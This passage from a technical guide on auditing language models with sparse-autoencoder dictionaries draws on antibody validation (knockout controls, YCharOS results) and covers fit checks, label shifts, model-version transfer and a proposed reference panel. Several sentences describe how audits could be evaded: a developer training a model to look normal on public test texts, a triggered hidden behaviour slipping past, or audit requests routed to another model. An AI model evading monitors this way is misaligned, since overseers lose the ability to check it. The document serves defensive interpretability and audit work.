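| One band | No band | The antibody binds its target and, in these conditions, nothing else that shows |
| Several bands | The target's band is gone, others remain | The antibody binds its target and other proteins |
| One or more bands | The same bands | The antibody binds something other than its target |
| No band | No band | The antibody doesn't work here, or the cells make too little of the protein |

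The last row is ambiguous, so testing many antibodies together helps. If at least one gives a band that disappears in the knockout cells, the protein must be present in the unedited cells, and the antibodies that gave no band have failed.

A single band of the expected size is weak evidence without a knockout control, because many proteins have similar weights. Yet it is the evidence that buyers value most. *Inadequate antibody validation places substantial numbers of animal and human tissue samples* (Biddle, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 107 researchers in which 70% rated such a band important, compared with 64% for a knockout or similar genetic control. Some cell lines are natural knockouts. MCF-7 cells, for example, can't make caspase-3, so researchers who reported finding it in them had in effect run a negative control without recognizing that it had failed, if their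 cells really were MCF-7.

For immunofluorescence, testers dye the unedited and knockout cells different colours and mix them in one dish, so that both appear in the same picture under the same lighting. In *Scaling of an antibody validation procedure enables quantification of antibody performance*, Ayoubi, Ryan and colleagues (2023) count an antibody as successful if the unedited cells glow at least 1.5 times as brightly as the knockout cells and the signal stands out from the background. This is a modest requirement, because at exactly 1.5 times, two thirds of the light from the unedited cells would remain without the target.

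Their criterion for immunoprecipitation is that the antibody captures at least 10% of the target in the sample. This tests whether the antibody can capture the target, but not what else it captures.

### C9ORF72: sixteen antibodies for one protein

*Implementation of an antibody characterization procedure* (Laflamme, McKeever and colleagues, 2019) describes how this routine was developed on the protein C9ORF72. Mutations in its gene are the most common genetic abnormality in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that causes progressive paralysis. Published papers disagreed about where in the cell the protein is found, and Laflamme and colleagues suspected the antibodies were the cause.

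They found more than 100 C9ORF72 antibodies for sale, but many were the same product under another company's name. After removing the duplicates they had 14, and they added two from a public research unit. Two antibodies from the company GeneTex show how little one test reveals about the next:

| Antibody | Western blot | Immunoprecipitation | Immunofluorescence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTX634482 | Best of the 16: one band, absent in knockout cells | No appreciable capture | No specific signal |
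| GTX632041 | Binds the target, with extra bands on long exposure | Best of the 16: captures about 70% of the protein | The only one of the 16 that works |

A laboratory that chose the antibody that did best in the blot test and used it under the microscope would have been looking at something other than C9ORF72. The blot result itself was excellent. Laflamme and colleagues had also made cells with one working copy of the gene instead of two, and the blot signal fell by about half in these cells, as it should.

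The results also depended on the cells. No antibody worked in immunofluorescence in HEK-293, the first cell line the team tried. GTX632041 worked only after the team switched to U2OS cells, which make more of the protein. GTX634482 gave clean blots of HEK-293 cells and mouse brain but showed extra bands in several other human lines. Three antibodies that did not specifically detect the human protein could detect the mouse version.

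Some results did carry over. *Validated assays for the quantification of C9orf72 human pathology* later tested nine commercial antibodies on blots of human motor neurons, the cells that ALS destroys, with knockout neurons as the control. Only four were specific, including both GeneTex antibodies.

Laflamme and colleagues found that highly cited papers had used antibodies that don't bind C9ORF72. Using the antibody GTX632041, they located the protein in the compartments where cells digest material.

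### Five validation strategies

A knockout is not always possible, because cells die without certain genes and nobody can edit a stored sample of human tissue. In 2016, an international working group (Uhlen and colleagues) proposed five strategies for validating antibodies and recommended using at least one, preferably more, for each application.

| Strategy | What the researcher does | What a good result supports | What it can't rule out |
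|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | Removes the target (knockout) or reduces it (knockdown) | The signal comes from the target | Different behaviour in other samples; after a knockdown, leftover signal is hard to interpret |
| Orthogonal | Compares the signal across samples with a measurement that uses no antibody, such as RNA levels | The signal rises and falls with the target | Binding to a similar protein; RNA levels are also a poor guide to the amount of some proteins |
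| Independent antibodies | Compares two antibodies to different epitopes of the target | Both bind the same thing, probably the target | A pattern that many proteins share, or one antibody under two names |
| Tagged protein | Makes cells produce extra target with a tag that is detectable separately | The antibody can bind the target | Binding to other proteins, which the unnaturally large amount of target may hide |
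| Capture and mass spectrometry | Pulls proteins out with the antibody and identifies them | The target is among them | Whether another protein bound the antibody or was attached to the target |

Comparing two antibodies can mislead, because suppliers often don't disclose the epitope and companies resell each other's products. Kahn and colleagues warn that a scientist may compare an antibody with itself and take the agreement as confirmation. The team that checked its ALVA-31 results on PC-3 cells made the same mistake with cell lines.

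Specialists disagree about mass spectrometry. Laflamme and colleagues rank it with the genetic strategy as the most useful of the five strategies, while Kahn and colleagues, including Laflamme, give it the lowest rating for specificity. The C9ORF72 work suggests that it is much more informative when combined with a knockout. The antibody GTX632041 pulled out two proteins known to attach to C9ORF72, and neither appeared when the team repeated the experiment on knockout cells. It also pulled out large amounts of clathrin heavy chain, but nearly as much came out of the knockout cells, so C9ORF72 could not explain its presence. The experiment couldn't show whether the clathrin had bound to the antibody or to something else in the tube.

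The choice of strategy makes a large difference. Ayoubi and colleagues checked suppliers' recommendations against their own knockout tests. In immunofluorescence, only 38% of the antibodies that suppliers recommended on orthogonal evidence passed, compared with 16 of the 20 recommended on genetic evidence. In western blots the gap was small, with 80% of the orthogonal group and 89% of the genetic group detecting their target. An antibody that has passed "one of the five strategies" may therefore have passed a demanding test or an easy one. *Enhanced validation of antibodies for research applications* reports more than 6,000 antibodies that met this standard for western blots.

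### Results for 614 commercial antibodies

YCharOS, short for Antibody Characterization through Open Science, is a Canadian company that obtains antibodies and knockout cells from manufacturers for independent testing. Ayoubi and colleagues, mostly at McGill University in Montreal, did the laboratory work. Their paper in *eLife* covers 614 antibodies for 65 proteins, most of them linked to brain diseases. Ten companies, which together account for about 27% of world antibody production, chose which of their products to submit.

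The team tested every antibody in all three methods, whatever the supplier recommended, except that it left out proteins that cells secrete when it tested immunofluorescence. These are the success rates by type:

| Type | Antibodies | Western blot | Immunoprecipitation | Immunofluorescence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyclonal | 258 | 27% | 39% | 22% |
| Monoclonal | 165 | 41% | 32% | 31% |
| Recombinant | 191 | 67% | 54% | 48% |

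Recombinant antibodies performed best in every method, but the technology may not be the only reason. They are newer products, and the manufacturers told the team that they had tested these antibodies more thoroughly.

Suppliers' recommendations were a poor guide to which antibodies worked for a given use. Of 578 antibodies recommended for western blots, 44% bound only their target, 35% bound it along with other proteins, and 21% failed. Only 39% of those recommended for immunofluorescence worked. Of the antibodies with no recommendation for immunoprecipitation, 37% worked for it. They probably lacked the recommendation because nobody had tested them for that use.

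However, the team found a working renewable antibody for 50 of the 65 proteins in western blots, 49 in immunoprecipitation, and 30 of 56 in immunofluorescence. A researcher who picked at random would often have bought an antibody that failed even though another supplier sold one that worked.

Ayoubi and colleagues then used a citation database to find papers that had used the antibodies that failed. Of 2,010 papers that used a tested antibody for western blots, 31% had used one that failed. The figure was 35% of 105 papers for immunoprecipitation and 22% of 548 for immunofluorescence. Across the three uses, about 12 papers per protein had used a failed antibody. The team read 112 of the immunofluorescence papers and found that 88% contained no validation data for the antibody.

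From this they estimate that 20 to 30% of published antibody figures may come from antibodies that don't recognize their target. The estimate depends on these 65 proteins being typical, and some of the papers may have used an antibody successfully in other cells or under another protocol. The team usually started from the supplier's recommended concentration, which isn't always the best.

The manufacturers saw the reports before publication. Results for 409 antibodies conflicted with the manufacturers' recommendations. They withdrew 73 of these products and changed the recommended uses of 153, more than half in total, even though the project had no power to make them act. The other 183 were unchanged when the paper appeared.

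The companies hadn't done this testing themselves partly for financial reasons. Ayoubi and colleagues put the cost of testing the antibodies for one protein at about $25,000, while most antibody products bring in less than $5,000 in total sales.

### The programme up to 2026

Only Good Antibodies is a research community based at the University of Leicester that works with YCharOS. By 2026 its database held results for 1,617 antibodies against the products of 155 genes. Four laboratories now do the testing, and they have added a fourth method, flow cytometry, which measures antibodies on individual cells in a stream of liquid.

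*A validated antibody toolbox for ALS research* (Ayoubi, MacDougall and colleagues, November 2026) reports on 303 antibodies for 33 proteins connected with ALS. In western blots, 80% detected their target, but this figure evidently includes antibodies that also bind other proteins. The earlier study's figure was 79% when counted the same way and 44% when those antibodies were excluded.

The success rate in immunofluorescence was 46%, up from the 36.5% that Biddle, Stylianou and colleagues reported for the first 614 antibodies. Part of that rise may be because the team left five proteins for which no antibody worked out of its reports. Leaving them out was reasonable, since without one working antibody the team couldn't tell bad antibodies from bad test conditions, but it removes failures from the total.

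The newer work also filled some gaps. Only one of 16 antibodies for the protein PFN1 worked in immunoprecipitation, and it was a recombinant that the project's partners had made.

Researchers' habits have changed less. Biddle, Cooper and colleagues followed up the 97 of the original 614 antibodies that had failed every test. They found published papers for 35 of them, and 19 of those 35 antibodies were still on sale. Of 760 papers that used these antibodies, 640 presented no validation evidence, although 72% of the researchers in the survey said they had used at least one of the five strategies.

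Twenty papers did report a knockout control for an antibody that had failed all of YCharOS's tests. However, 15 of the controls used mouse tissue, whereas YCharOS had tested binding to the human protein. Fourteen of the 20 papers used the antibody to stain cells or tissue, but only four had run the knockout control in that kind of experiment.

### Characterizing antibodies without rating them

YCharOS says on its *About us* page, "We characterize antibodies; we do not validate or rate them." Its reports show the blots and microscope images for every antibody, and readers judge the results for themselves.

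Kahn and colleagues similarly distinguish characterization, which describes how an antibody performs in various standard tests, from validation, which establishes that it works in one laboratory's particular experiment. An outside tester can characterize an antibody, but only the user knows the cells, species and protocol that matter for validation. YCharOS therefore advises users to run at least a knockdown control of their own, even for an antibody that did well in its tests.

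One of the *eLife* reviewers complained that readers had to download a report for each protein and look through all the images, and that the reports drew no conclusions. In their published reply, Ayoubi and colleagues say they decided against ratings after consulting the industry partners, because the right choice also depends on things such as the antibody's type, the species and the price. A better reason against ratings comes from another reviewer's comment that an excellent antibody at too high a concentration may bind other proteins and end up in the wrong category. Ayoubi and colleagues agreed that they hadn't optimized every concentration. YCharOS also doesn't repeat its experiments on separate batches of cells, according to *A guide to selecting high-performing renewable antibodies for KIF5A*, so a borderline result might come out differently next time.

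The manufacturers' part in the decision deserves some suspicion, since no company wants its product to get a public failing grade. But these companies also withdrew dozens of antibodies without that pressure.

The main weakness of the policy is that it requires a lot of effort from users. In the survey by Biddle, Cooper and colleagues, 78% said previous use in their laboratory was important when they chose an antibody, and only a third had heard of the five strategies. People who choose this way are unlikely to compare ten blots. The testers also can't avoid judging antibodies altogether. To calculate the success rates in *eLife*, Ayoubi and colleagues had to classify every antibody as a success or failure by published criteria.

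Only Good Antibodies now adds the missing verdicts by turning the YCharOS data into a recommendation for each method and linking every recommendation to the raw images. It took no part in generating the ALS data, but two of its three leaders co-wrote that paper, so testing and judging are not fully separate. Even so, this seems better than raw images alone or a single grade per product, because a busy researcher gets an answer for a specific use and anyone who doubts it can check the images.

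General scores have had little success in this field. Kahn and colleagues note that few people adopted a scoring system proposed at a 2016 meeting. *Actionable solutions to address antibody validation failures* (Blades, Biddle and colleagues, 2026) reports how a panel of 32 experts rated 33 possible reforms in 2025. The panel rejected only one, a tiered score or badge for papers with better antibody reporting. That proposal would have graded papers rather than antibodies, though, and the panel objected mainly because it thought journals couldn't realistically introduce it.

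### What a negative control has to remove

A knockout is convincing because it removes the target and leaves almost everything else alone. Many common controls do only one of these. Some compare two unrelated cell lines, one of which lacks the target, but the lines also differ in thousands of other proteins. A knockdown leaves some of the target behind and can disturb unrelated genes. Some researchers leave out the antibody and add only the dye that would make it visible. This detects stray dye, but it can't show what the antibody binds, because it removes the antibody instead of the target.

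Even a knockout is not always a conclusive test of an antibody. An alternative form of the protein may survive the edit. Losing the target may also lower the amount of another protein that the antibody binds, and the signal would then drop even if the antibody doesn't bind the target.

An auditor checking a latent labelled "deception" needs a control like the biologist's gene knockout. If the latent is active in conversations where someone lies and inactive in recipes, it might be responding to dialogue, conflict or the word "honestly". A better control keeps the conversation the same and changes only whether the speaker believes what they say. Switching off the latent instead tests its effect on the model, and a random baseline tests the dictionary as a whole. The auditor's control will usually be less clean than the biologist's, because CRISPR can disable a gene at a known location, but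 nobody has an equally dependable way to remove a single concept from a language model.

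## Checking that an artifact fits the model being audited

An SAE that works well on one model or one kind of text can fail on another, just as an antibody that works in a western blot can fail under the microscope. The failure is easy to miss because an SAE turns any vector of the right length into a set of active latents, each with a label that somebody can look up. Auditors therefore need to check that the SAE fits the model and text they are auditing before they interpret any latents.

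### What has to match

Anyone who uses an SAE has to reproduce many details that its maker chose during training. The released files record some of these details, but others may appear only in the training code.

| What must match | Typical mistake | How it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Using a pretrained model's dictionary on a chat model or a later update | Higher reconstruction error and loss increase, sometimes only in late layers |
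| Layer and attachment point | Reading the residual stream after a layer instead of before it | Higher error on every text |
| Normalization | Feeding in raw activations when the SAE expects rescaled ones | L0 far too high or far too low |
| Bias handling | Not subtracting the decoder's offset before encoding | Wrong L0 and similar errors on every token |
| Tokenization | Leaving out the marker that opens a text, or the chat formatting | Errors that start at the first tokens or around the formatting |
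| Numerical precision | Running the model with coarser numbers | Small differences everywhere; latents near their thresholds switch on or off |
| Context length | Using long documents with an SAE trained on short ones | Good scores early in a text and bad ones later |
| Type of text | Using an SAE trained on web pages to read conversations | Higher error on the new texts only |

Normalization is easy to get wrong because conventions vary. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), which applies SAEs to a model of patients' disease histories, uses dictionaries that work in rescaled units, so restoring the original activations requires knowing the scale of each input.

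An auditor who uses the wrong scale or skips a preprocessing step can get the wrong latent strength without seeing an error message. Suppose the encoder takes the activation (3, 2) from the earlier example and, for a latent with direction (0.6, 0.8) and a threshold of 1, computes 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.4. If the auditor feeds in activations at a quarter of the right scale, the result is 0.85 and the latent doesn't activate. If instead the maker's code first subtracts an offset of (1, 1), the correct strength is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, but an auditor who skips the subtraction gets 3.4.

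### GPT-2 small: a reported loss of 3.33 and a measured loss of 6.45

GPT-2 small is an old OpenAI language model with 12 layers that researchers often use for experiments. In February 2024, Joseph Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* announced 12 SAEs, one for the residual stream entering each layer. Each had about 25,000 latents and had trained on 300 million tokens of web text. An outside researcher then evaluated two of them with separate code:

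| | Layer 1, reported | Layer 1, outside test | Layer 7, reported | Layer 7, outside test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 14.7 | 15 | 57.3 | 59.2 |
| Explained variance | 98.4% | 95% | 93.1% | 86% |
| Loss with the reconstruction | 3.33 | 6.45 | 3.45 | 4.38 |

The unmodified model has a loss of about 3.3, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 27 equally likely tokens. A loss of 6.45 corresponds to about 630 tokens. This problem did not show up in L0, and most people would have accepted an explained variance of 95%.

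The outside researcher first suspected padding, the filler tokens that bring short texts up to a fixed length. Padding is easy to predict, so including it would have made the reported loss misleadingly low, but Bloom apparently used little of it. Bloom wondered whether the researcher had attached the SAEs at the wrong place, since "layer 1" in Bloom's release meant the stream before that layer. However, the researcher had checked the activations against a second software library, and the L0 values agreed. Different test text could also have explained the discrepancy, but the 6.45 came from a repeat test on the same web text collection that Bloom had used for training.

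Bloom then tried one of the other researcher's dictionaries in his own code, and it performed badly. Adding the decoder's offset to the activations seemed to fix it, so he wrongly concluded that the two programs handled the offset differently. Both subtracted it, and the change helped with only some of the researcher's other dictionaries.

A third researcher, Logan Riggs, found the cause. Bloom had trained and evaluated the SAEs on contexts of 128 tokens, while the outside test used longer ones. The SAEs performed as reported on the first 128 tokens and much worse after that. When the outside researcher cut the test texts to 128 tokens, the results matched Bloom's. GPT-2 small accepts up to 1,024 tokens, so in a text of that length, seven eighths of the positions are outside the range the SAEs were trained on.

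A likely reason is that GPT-2 marks word order by adding a separately learned vector at each position, and the SAEs were never trained on the vectors for later positions. The outside researcher's dictionaries for Pythia-70M, which marks order differently, were also trained on texts of at most 128 tokens but did not fail on longer ones. Their training texts varied in length, though, which may also have helped.

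Both losses were correct for the texts used. The outside researcher suggested publishing the loss increase at the training length and at arbitrary lengths. Plotting the increase by token position would be even better, because it would show where the dictionary stops working.

A smaller disagreement came from the formula for explained variance. Bloom had compared the SAE's error with the size of the activations instead of their variation around the average. In the earlier example, this would have raised the score from 96% to 1 − 0.2/13 = 98.5%. Bloom recalculated his scores and found little change, but auditors who compare explained variance across releases should check which formula each maker used.

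Someone also found an error in the training code the day after the release. Some latents "die" during training, or stop firing. A technique called ghost gradients is supposed to revive them by pushing them towards whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Bloom's code set negative inputs to zero at this step, so small changes to a dead latent had no effect and the technique could not revive it. His later tests showed that the SAEs were still good. Few latents had died in the later layers because he had also reduced the number of latents. The error therefore affected his explanation of why the SAEs were good more than the SAEs themselves, and no fit test would have caught it.

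### Off-by-one errors and swapped labels in cancer research

Equally simple mistakes once affected the treatment of cancer patients. In 2006, a group at Duke University published a method for predicting which drugs would help a patient. For each drug, they picked the most sensitive and most resistant cell lines from the NCI-60 panel, found the genes whose activity differed most between them, and looked for the same pattern in patients. In *Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines*, Baggerly and Coombes (2009) tried to reconstruct the results of this and later papers from the raw data.

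The published list of 45 genes for the drug cisplatin did not separate sensitive cells from resistant ones. But when Baggerly and Coombes replaced each gene with the one in the next row of the data table, they reproduced the published figure exactly. A one-row shift in the list explained 41 of the entries. The other four were measurements of DNA repair genes that the original paper had highlighted as biological support for its result, and two of those were not on the type of chip used in the experiment.

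For doxorubicin, the published test had 23 sensitive patients and 99 resistant ones, while the source data had 94 sensitive and 28 resistant. The labels on the training cells were the wrong way round, and only 84 of the 122 test samples were distinct. These problems survived two published corrections. The labels for pemetrexed were reversed too, although a lung cancer trial was using a predictor from this work to choose between pemetrexed and cisplatin. (The lists for doxorubicin and pemetrexed also include both MDA-MB-435 and M14, so they count one patient's cells as two cell lines.)

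The labels for a shared dictionary usually sit in a separate table, and only a row number connects each label to its latent. If the table is shifted by one row, nearly every label is wrong, but explained variance, L0 and loss increase don't change. An auditor can catch this error only by running text that should activate particular latents and checking whether they activate.

Baggerly and Coombes argue that such errors survive because researchers have an intuition for how a single marker should behave but not for how a 50-gene signature should. Auditors have even less intuition for 262,000 latents. The two statisticians started writing analyses that anyone can rerun, recording software versions, and labeling data by name instead of relying on row order or codes such as 0 and 1. These habits prevent mix-ups but can't make a bad method work. When Baggerly and Coombes applied the Duke method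 without the errors, its predictions were no better than chance.

### Dictionaries on models that have had further training

Developers keep training their models, and training a new sparse autoencoder (SAE) each time takes a lot of compute. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested whether an existing SAE still works after the model is trained further. They trained SAEs on a middle layer of the base (pretrained) and chat versions of three models, then tried each SAE on the other version of the same model.

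In the chat version of Mistral-7B, the base model's SAE gave almost the same loss as an SAE made for the chat model, though with more active latents. Results for Qwen 1.5 0.5B were similar. The SAEs for Gemma v1 2B did not transfer, and the weights of its base and chat versions were unusually far apart. Successful transfer in one model family is therefore weak evidence that SAEs will transfer in another.

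Kissane and colleagues got these successes after leaving out activations of extreme size, which the swapped SAEs reconstructed very badly. Such activations occurred on only about 0.2% of tokens in the Mistral chat model, but errors in reconstructing them spread to the rest of the computation. About half occurred on the marker that opens a text, and most of the others on line breaks, which are common in chat formatting. An auditor who reads real conversations can't simply leave these activations out.

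Researchers often report the share of loss that a dictionary "recovers" relative to setting the activation to zero, which can make a poor fit look good. The Mistral chat model had a loss of 1.70 normally and 10.37 with the activation set to zero. A dictionary that raised the loss to 1.87 would recover 98% of the difference, even though the model's perplexity would be about 19% higher than normal. Kissane and colleagues themselves call the zeroed activation an unrealistic comparison.

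To repair the fit, the researchers continued training the base SAE on five million tokens of the chat model's activations, compared with 800 million for a new SAE. They got similar scores without leaving anything out, but did not check whether the latents were still as easy to interpret.

SAEs may transfer worst between model versions at late layers. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took SAEs from the base version of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model that starts from masked text and fills it in over several passes, and put them into the instruction-tuned version at six layers. At layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, these SAEs worked almost as well as ones made for the tuned model. At layer 27, the deepest, they raised the loss more than the tuned model's own SAEs did, especially on the tuned model's own replies. An auditor who tested only a middle layer would have missed this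 difference.

Wang and colleagues also found that inserting an SAE into the early layers of a diffusion model can lower the loss. A faithful copy of the activations would leave the loss unchanged, so a drop, like a rise, shows that the SAE has altered the computation. A fit test should therefore flag large changes in either direction.

### Retraining on a model's own output

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, November 2026) tracks dictionaries over five generations of training in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. The researchers trained each generation on about five million tokens of text written by the previous one. They also trained a control copy of each model on the same amount of real text.

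By the fifth generation, the self-trained Pythia had 2.13 times the perplexity of its control, and Gemma 1.46 times. (Perplexity expresses a model's uncertainty about the next token as an equivalent number of equally likely tokens.) The original SAEs fitted the self-trained Pythia worse with every generation, whatever their width or type. In Gemma, layer 5 hardly changed, layer 12 developed a moderate gap, and layer 19 developed a large one.

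Gupte and colleagues define the excess error of a stale dictionary as its error minus the error of the best dictionary of the same size for the changed model. In a simplified case without sparsity, suppose activations have a variance of 4 along one axis and 1 along the other, and the dictionary has a single direction along the first axis, so its error is 1. Further training then rotates the activations by 30 degrees. The old direction now leaves an error of 4 × sin²30° + 1 × cos²30° = 1.75, while the best single direction, which rotates with the activations, still leaves 1. The excess error is 0.75, and it arises because the old direction no longer lines up with the activations.

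If this is right, further training of the SAE should fix the reconstruction, and it mostly did. In Pythia, however, simple classifiers trained to recognize things like a text's language or topic from one, two or five latents still did worse than on the control model. Classifiers that used all the latents did about as well as before, so the information was still there but spread across more latents. Gemma showed no consistent effect of this kind.

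Rotation could explain how reconstruction recovers when individual latents do not. If a concept activates one latent with a strength of 1 and a second with 0, turning both directions by 45 degrees in their shared plane changes the strengths to about 0.71 and −0.71. The reconstruction is identical, but neither latent tracks the concept as cleanly as the first one did. Real SAEs can't rotate this freely, because their strengths can't be negative and training penalizes extra active latents, so rotation remains a possible but undemonstrated explanation.

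These results are limited evidence because Gupte and colleagues trained only on a model's own text, which is harsher than what developers normally do, and ran each sequence of generations only once. The results may also understate the problem. They report damage relative to the control models, which cancels out any loss of fit that ordinary training also causes, so the old dictionary may fit poorly even when the reported damage is zero.

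### Whether a changed reading means a changed model

Some researchers use a fixed SAE dictionary to study how fine-tuning changes a model. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 3 1B on several tasks and encoded its activations with unchanged Gemma Scope 2 SAEs. The paper compares activations and SAE latents before and after fine-tuning by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. After training on 2,000 logical reasoning examples, the raw activations at layer 22 had a similarity of 0.960 to the originals, but the latents had a similarity of only 0.557.

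Chopra writes that because the SAEs are fixed, "any change in latent outputs after fine-tuning reflects a genuine representational shift." This is true in the narrow sense that, with the same text and software, a fixed SAE's output can change only if its input has changed. But the measured size of the change may still be wrong, and the labels may no longer describe what the model represents.

An SAE can greatly exaggerate a small change in an activation. Suppose two latents have directions 10 degrees apart, and the SAE activates only the closer one. If an activation between them moves from 2 degrees away from the first direction to 8 degrees away, the SAE switches to the second latent. The cosine similarity between the original and changed activations is 0.995, but the similarity between their latent vectors is zero, even though the two latents may mean almost the same thing. Thresholds have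 a similar effect, because a small change can turn off a latent that is only just active.

The raw similarity of 0.960 also allows a sizable difference between activations. It corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees, so two activations of equal length would differ by 28% of that length. This leaves room for a real change in the model, a misfit, or both. Chopra reports neither explained variance nor loss increase for the fine-tuned models, so we can't tell from his figures which of these occurred.

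In one of his own checks, the result depended heavily on which dictionary he used. After the model was trained on tool calling, 42.5% of the most disrupted latents at layer 22 had labels unrelated to any assistant skill in the dictionary with 16,000 latents, compared with 12% in the one with 262,000. The model and its training were the same both times, so the difference came from the dictionaries and their labels.

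An auditor can narrow down the explanation with a few more measurements. If explained variance or loss increase is much worse on the fine-tuned model, the dictionary no longer fits well enough to describe the change. If neither is much worse, the auditor can compare the dictionary's reconstructions before and after fine-tuning, since these stay similar when one latent only replaces a near-duplicate. The auditor can also take the same readings on another copy of the model, trained for as long on ordinary text, to see how much they change without the fine-tuning data. Finally, the auditor can continue training the dictionary on the fine-tuned model, test its latents again on clear examples, and check whether the difference remains.

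Some uses of a frozen dictionary produce results that can be checked against the model's behaviour, whether or not each latent still means what it used to. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses changes in a frozen SAE's latents as inputs to a statistical model that predicts how misaligned the fine-tuned model has become. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) uses a frozen dictionary's latents to prevent misalignment during fine-tuning, and the resulting behaviour shows whether this worked. An auditor who reports that a "deception" latent became more active has no such check unless they add one.

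Crosscoders can learn one dictionary for both versions of a model, which avoids relying on an old dictionary. However, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that a common way of training them can make a concept look new in the chat model when the base model has it too.

### Identifying the model behind an interface

All these tests need access to activations. An outside auditor may have only a text interface to a company's product and a downloaded copy of the weights that the company says it uses. The auditor can run the dictionary on the copy, but the findings apply to the product only if both are the same model. The name shown by the interface is weak evidence of a match, because the company can update the model, compress it or send some requests to a smaller one without changing the name. Asking the model what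 it is doesn't help much either, since models often get this wrong.

Comparing the copy's outputs with the served model's works better. Some interfaces return the probability of each token, and if the weights and settings are the same, these should match the copy's apart from small rounding differences. If the interface returns only text, the auditor has to estimate probabilities from repeated samples. Suppose the copy gives one next word a probability of 30% and the served model gives it 35%. The auditor needs about 675 samples to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the served model's probability is 30.5%, the auditor needs about 66,000. Using many prompts helps, especially ones where the copy gives several next words similar probabilities, because almost any model will complete "The capital of France is" the same way.

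Hidden instructions or different sampling settings can cause a mismatch even when the weights are the same. A match covers only the prompts and dates tested, and a company that recognized the test could route it to a different model. For an important safety claim, the auditor should ask to run the tests inside the company's system.

### A reference panel

The cases above suggest that makers should publish a small *reference panel* with every dictionary, and that auditors should have to pass it before using the dictionary. The limits in the table only illustrate this proposal. The maker would set the actual limits after repeated runs on different hardware.

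| Check | What the maker publishes | Example of a pass | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Fixed texts with their token numbers | All identical | Wrong tokenizer or missing markers |
| Activations | Some of the values at chosen tokens | Within 1% | Wrong model, layer or precision |
| Latents | The 20 strongest latents at those tokens | At least 19 the same, with strengths within 5% | Wrong scale, offset or dictionary file |
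| Labels | Short texts that should or shouldn't activate 50 named latents | All 50 behave as expected | A shifted or outdated label table |
| Loss increase | A limit for each range of token positions | Below the limit everywhere | Poor fit, or texts that are too long |

Two hundred texts of 500 tokens each would total 100,000 tokens, about as many as Kissane and colleagues used in their evaluations. The texts should include conversations, code and several languages, and some should be as long as the longest text in the audit.

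The auditor would first run the panel on the exact model the dictionary was made for. A failure here means something is wrong with the set-up. If the audited model is a different version, the auditor would then run the panel on that one too. Some activations and latents will probably miss their expected values, and since the set-up has already passed, this suggests that the model has changed. The loss limits and label tests then help show whether the dictionary is still usable. If the dictionary fails them, the auditor can adapt it and repeat the tests, or find another tool.

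Only the loss limit would have exposed the problem with the GPT-2 small SAEs, and only on texts longer than 128 tokens. Checking against expected values would not have exposed it, because the SAEs fail in the same way every time. If Bloom had recorded latent values on long texts, other people would have reproduced them exactly. The panel therefore needs limits that don't come from the dictionary's own past performance.

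The check can miss several kinds of problem. A fault that affects 1% of texts has a 13% chance of not appearing in 200 random ones, and a fault that affects one text in 10,000 has a 98% chance of not appearing. The panel tests only 50 labels and can't show that the dictionary contains the feature an auditor is looking for. A model with a hidden behaviour that needs a trigger could pass easily, since the panel is unlikely to contain the trigger. Because the texts are public, a developer could also train a model to look normal on them. Auditors should add private texts, though they can check only the loss increase on these because they have no expected latent values for them.

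Like STR profiling, the panel compares a sample with a published reference. STR profiling tests identity, which is easy to check for a dictionary file with a checksum. But an exact copy of a dictionary can still be wrong for a particular model, layer or length of text. A pass therefore applies to one combination of dictionary, model and kind of text, and the auditor has to rerun the panel when any of them changes.

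## Testing a dictionary against random controls and known answers

A dictionary can pass every check in the reference panel even if the model doesn't use its directions. To test whether latents match features, researchers have trained SAEs on artificial data with known features. They have also compared trained dictionaries with partly random ones, much as a biologist compares an antibody's signal in unedited and knockout cells.

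### Why a good reconstruction can use the wrong directions

Suppose a model represents "lying" with the direction (1, 0) and "lying about a test result" with (0, 1), each at a strength of 1. A lie about a test result activates both, giving (1, 1), while any other lie gives (1, 0). A dictionary with the two true directions reconstructs both activations perfectly, but it needs two latents for (1, 1). A dictionary with one latent for (1, 0) and another for (1, 1) also reconstructs both perfectly, with only one latent each. SAE training penalises each active latent, so it favours the second dictionary.

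A language model would probably label that dictionary's first latent "lying", because the latent is active on ordinary lies. But it is inactive when the lie is about a test result, a problem researchers call feature absorption. Explained variance is 100% for both dictionaries, so it can't distinguish them.

### Recovering 3,200 known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs recover known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so every SAE had the right size and sparsity for the data.

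The types included TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK keeps the strongest latents across a whole batch of activations, so some activations can use more latents than others. Matryoshka must also reconstruct activations using only the first part of its dictionary. A feature counted as recovered if some latent pointed in nearly the same direction.

In the first version of the test, all the features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK recovered three, while TopK recovered 99.9%.

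In the second version, some features appeared in one activation out of 16 and others in one out of 300,000, which is closer to how concepts occur in real text. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. At these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so a dictionary can miss the other 92% and still explain a respectable share of the variance.

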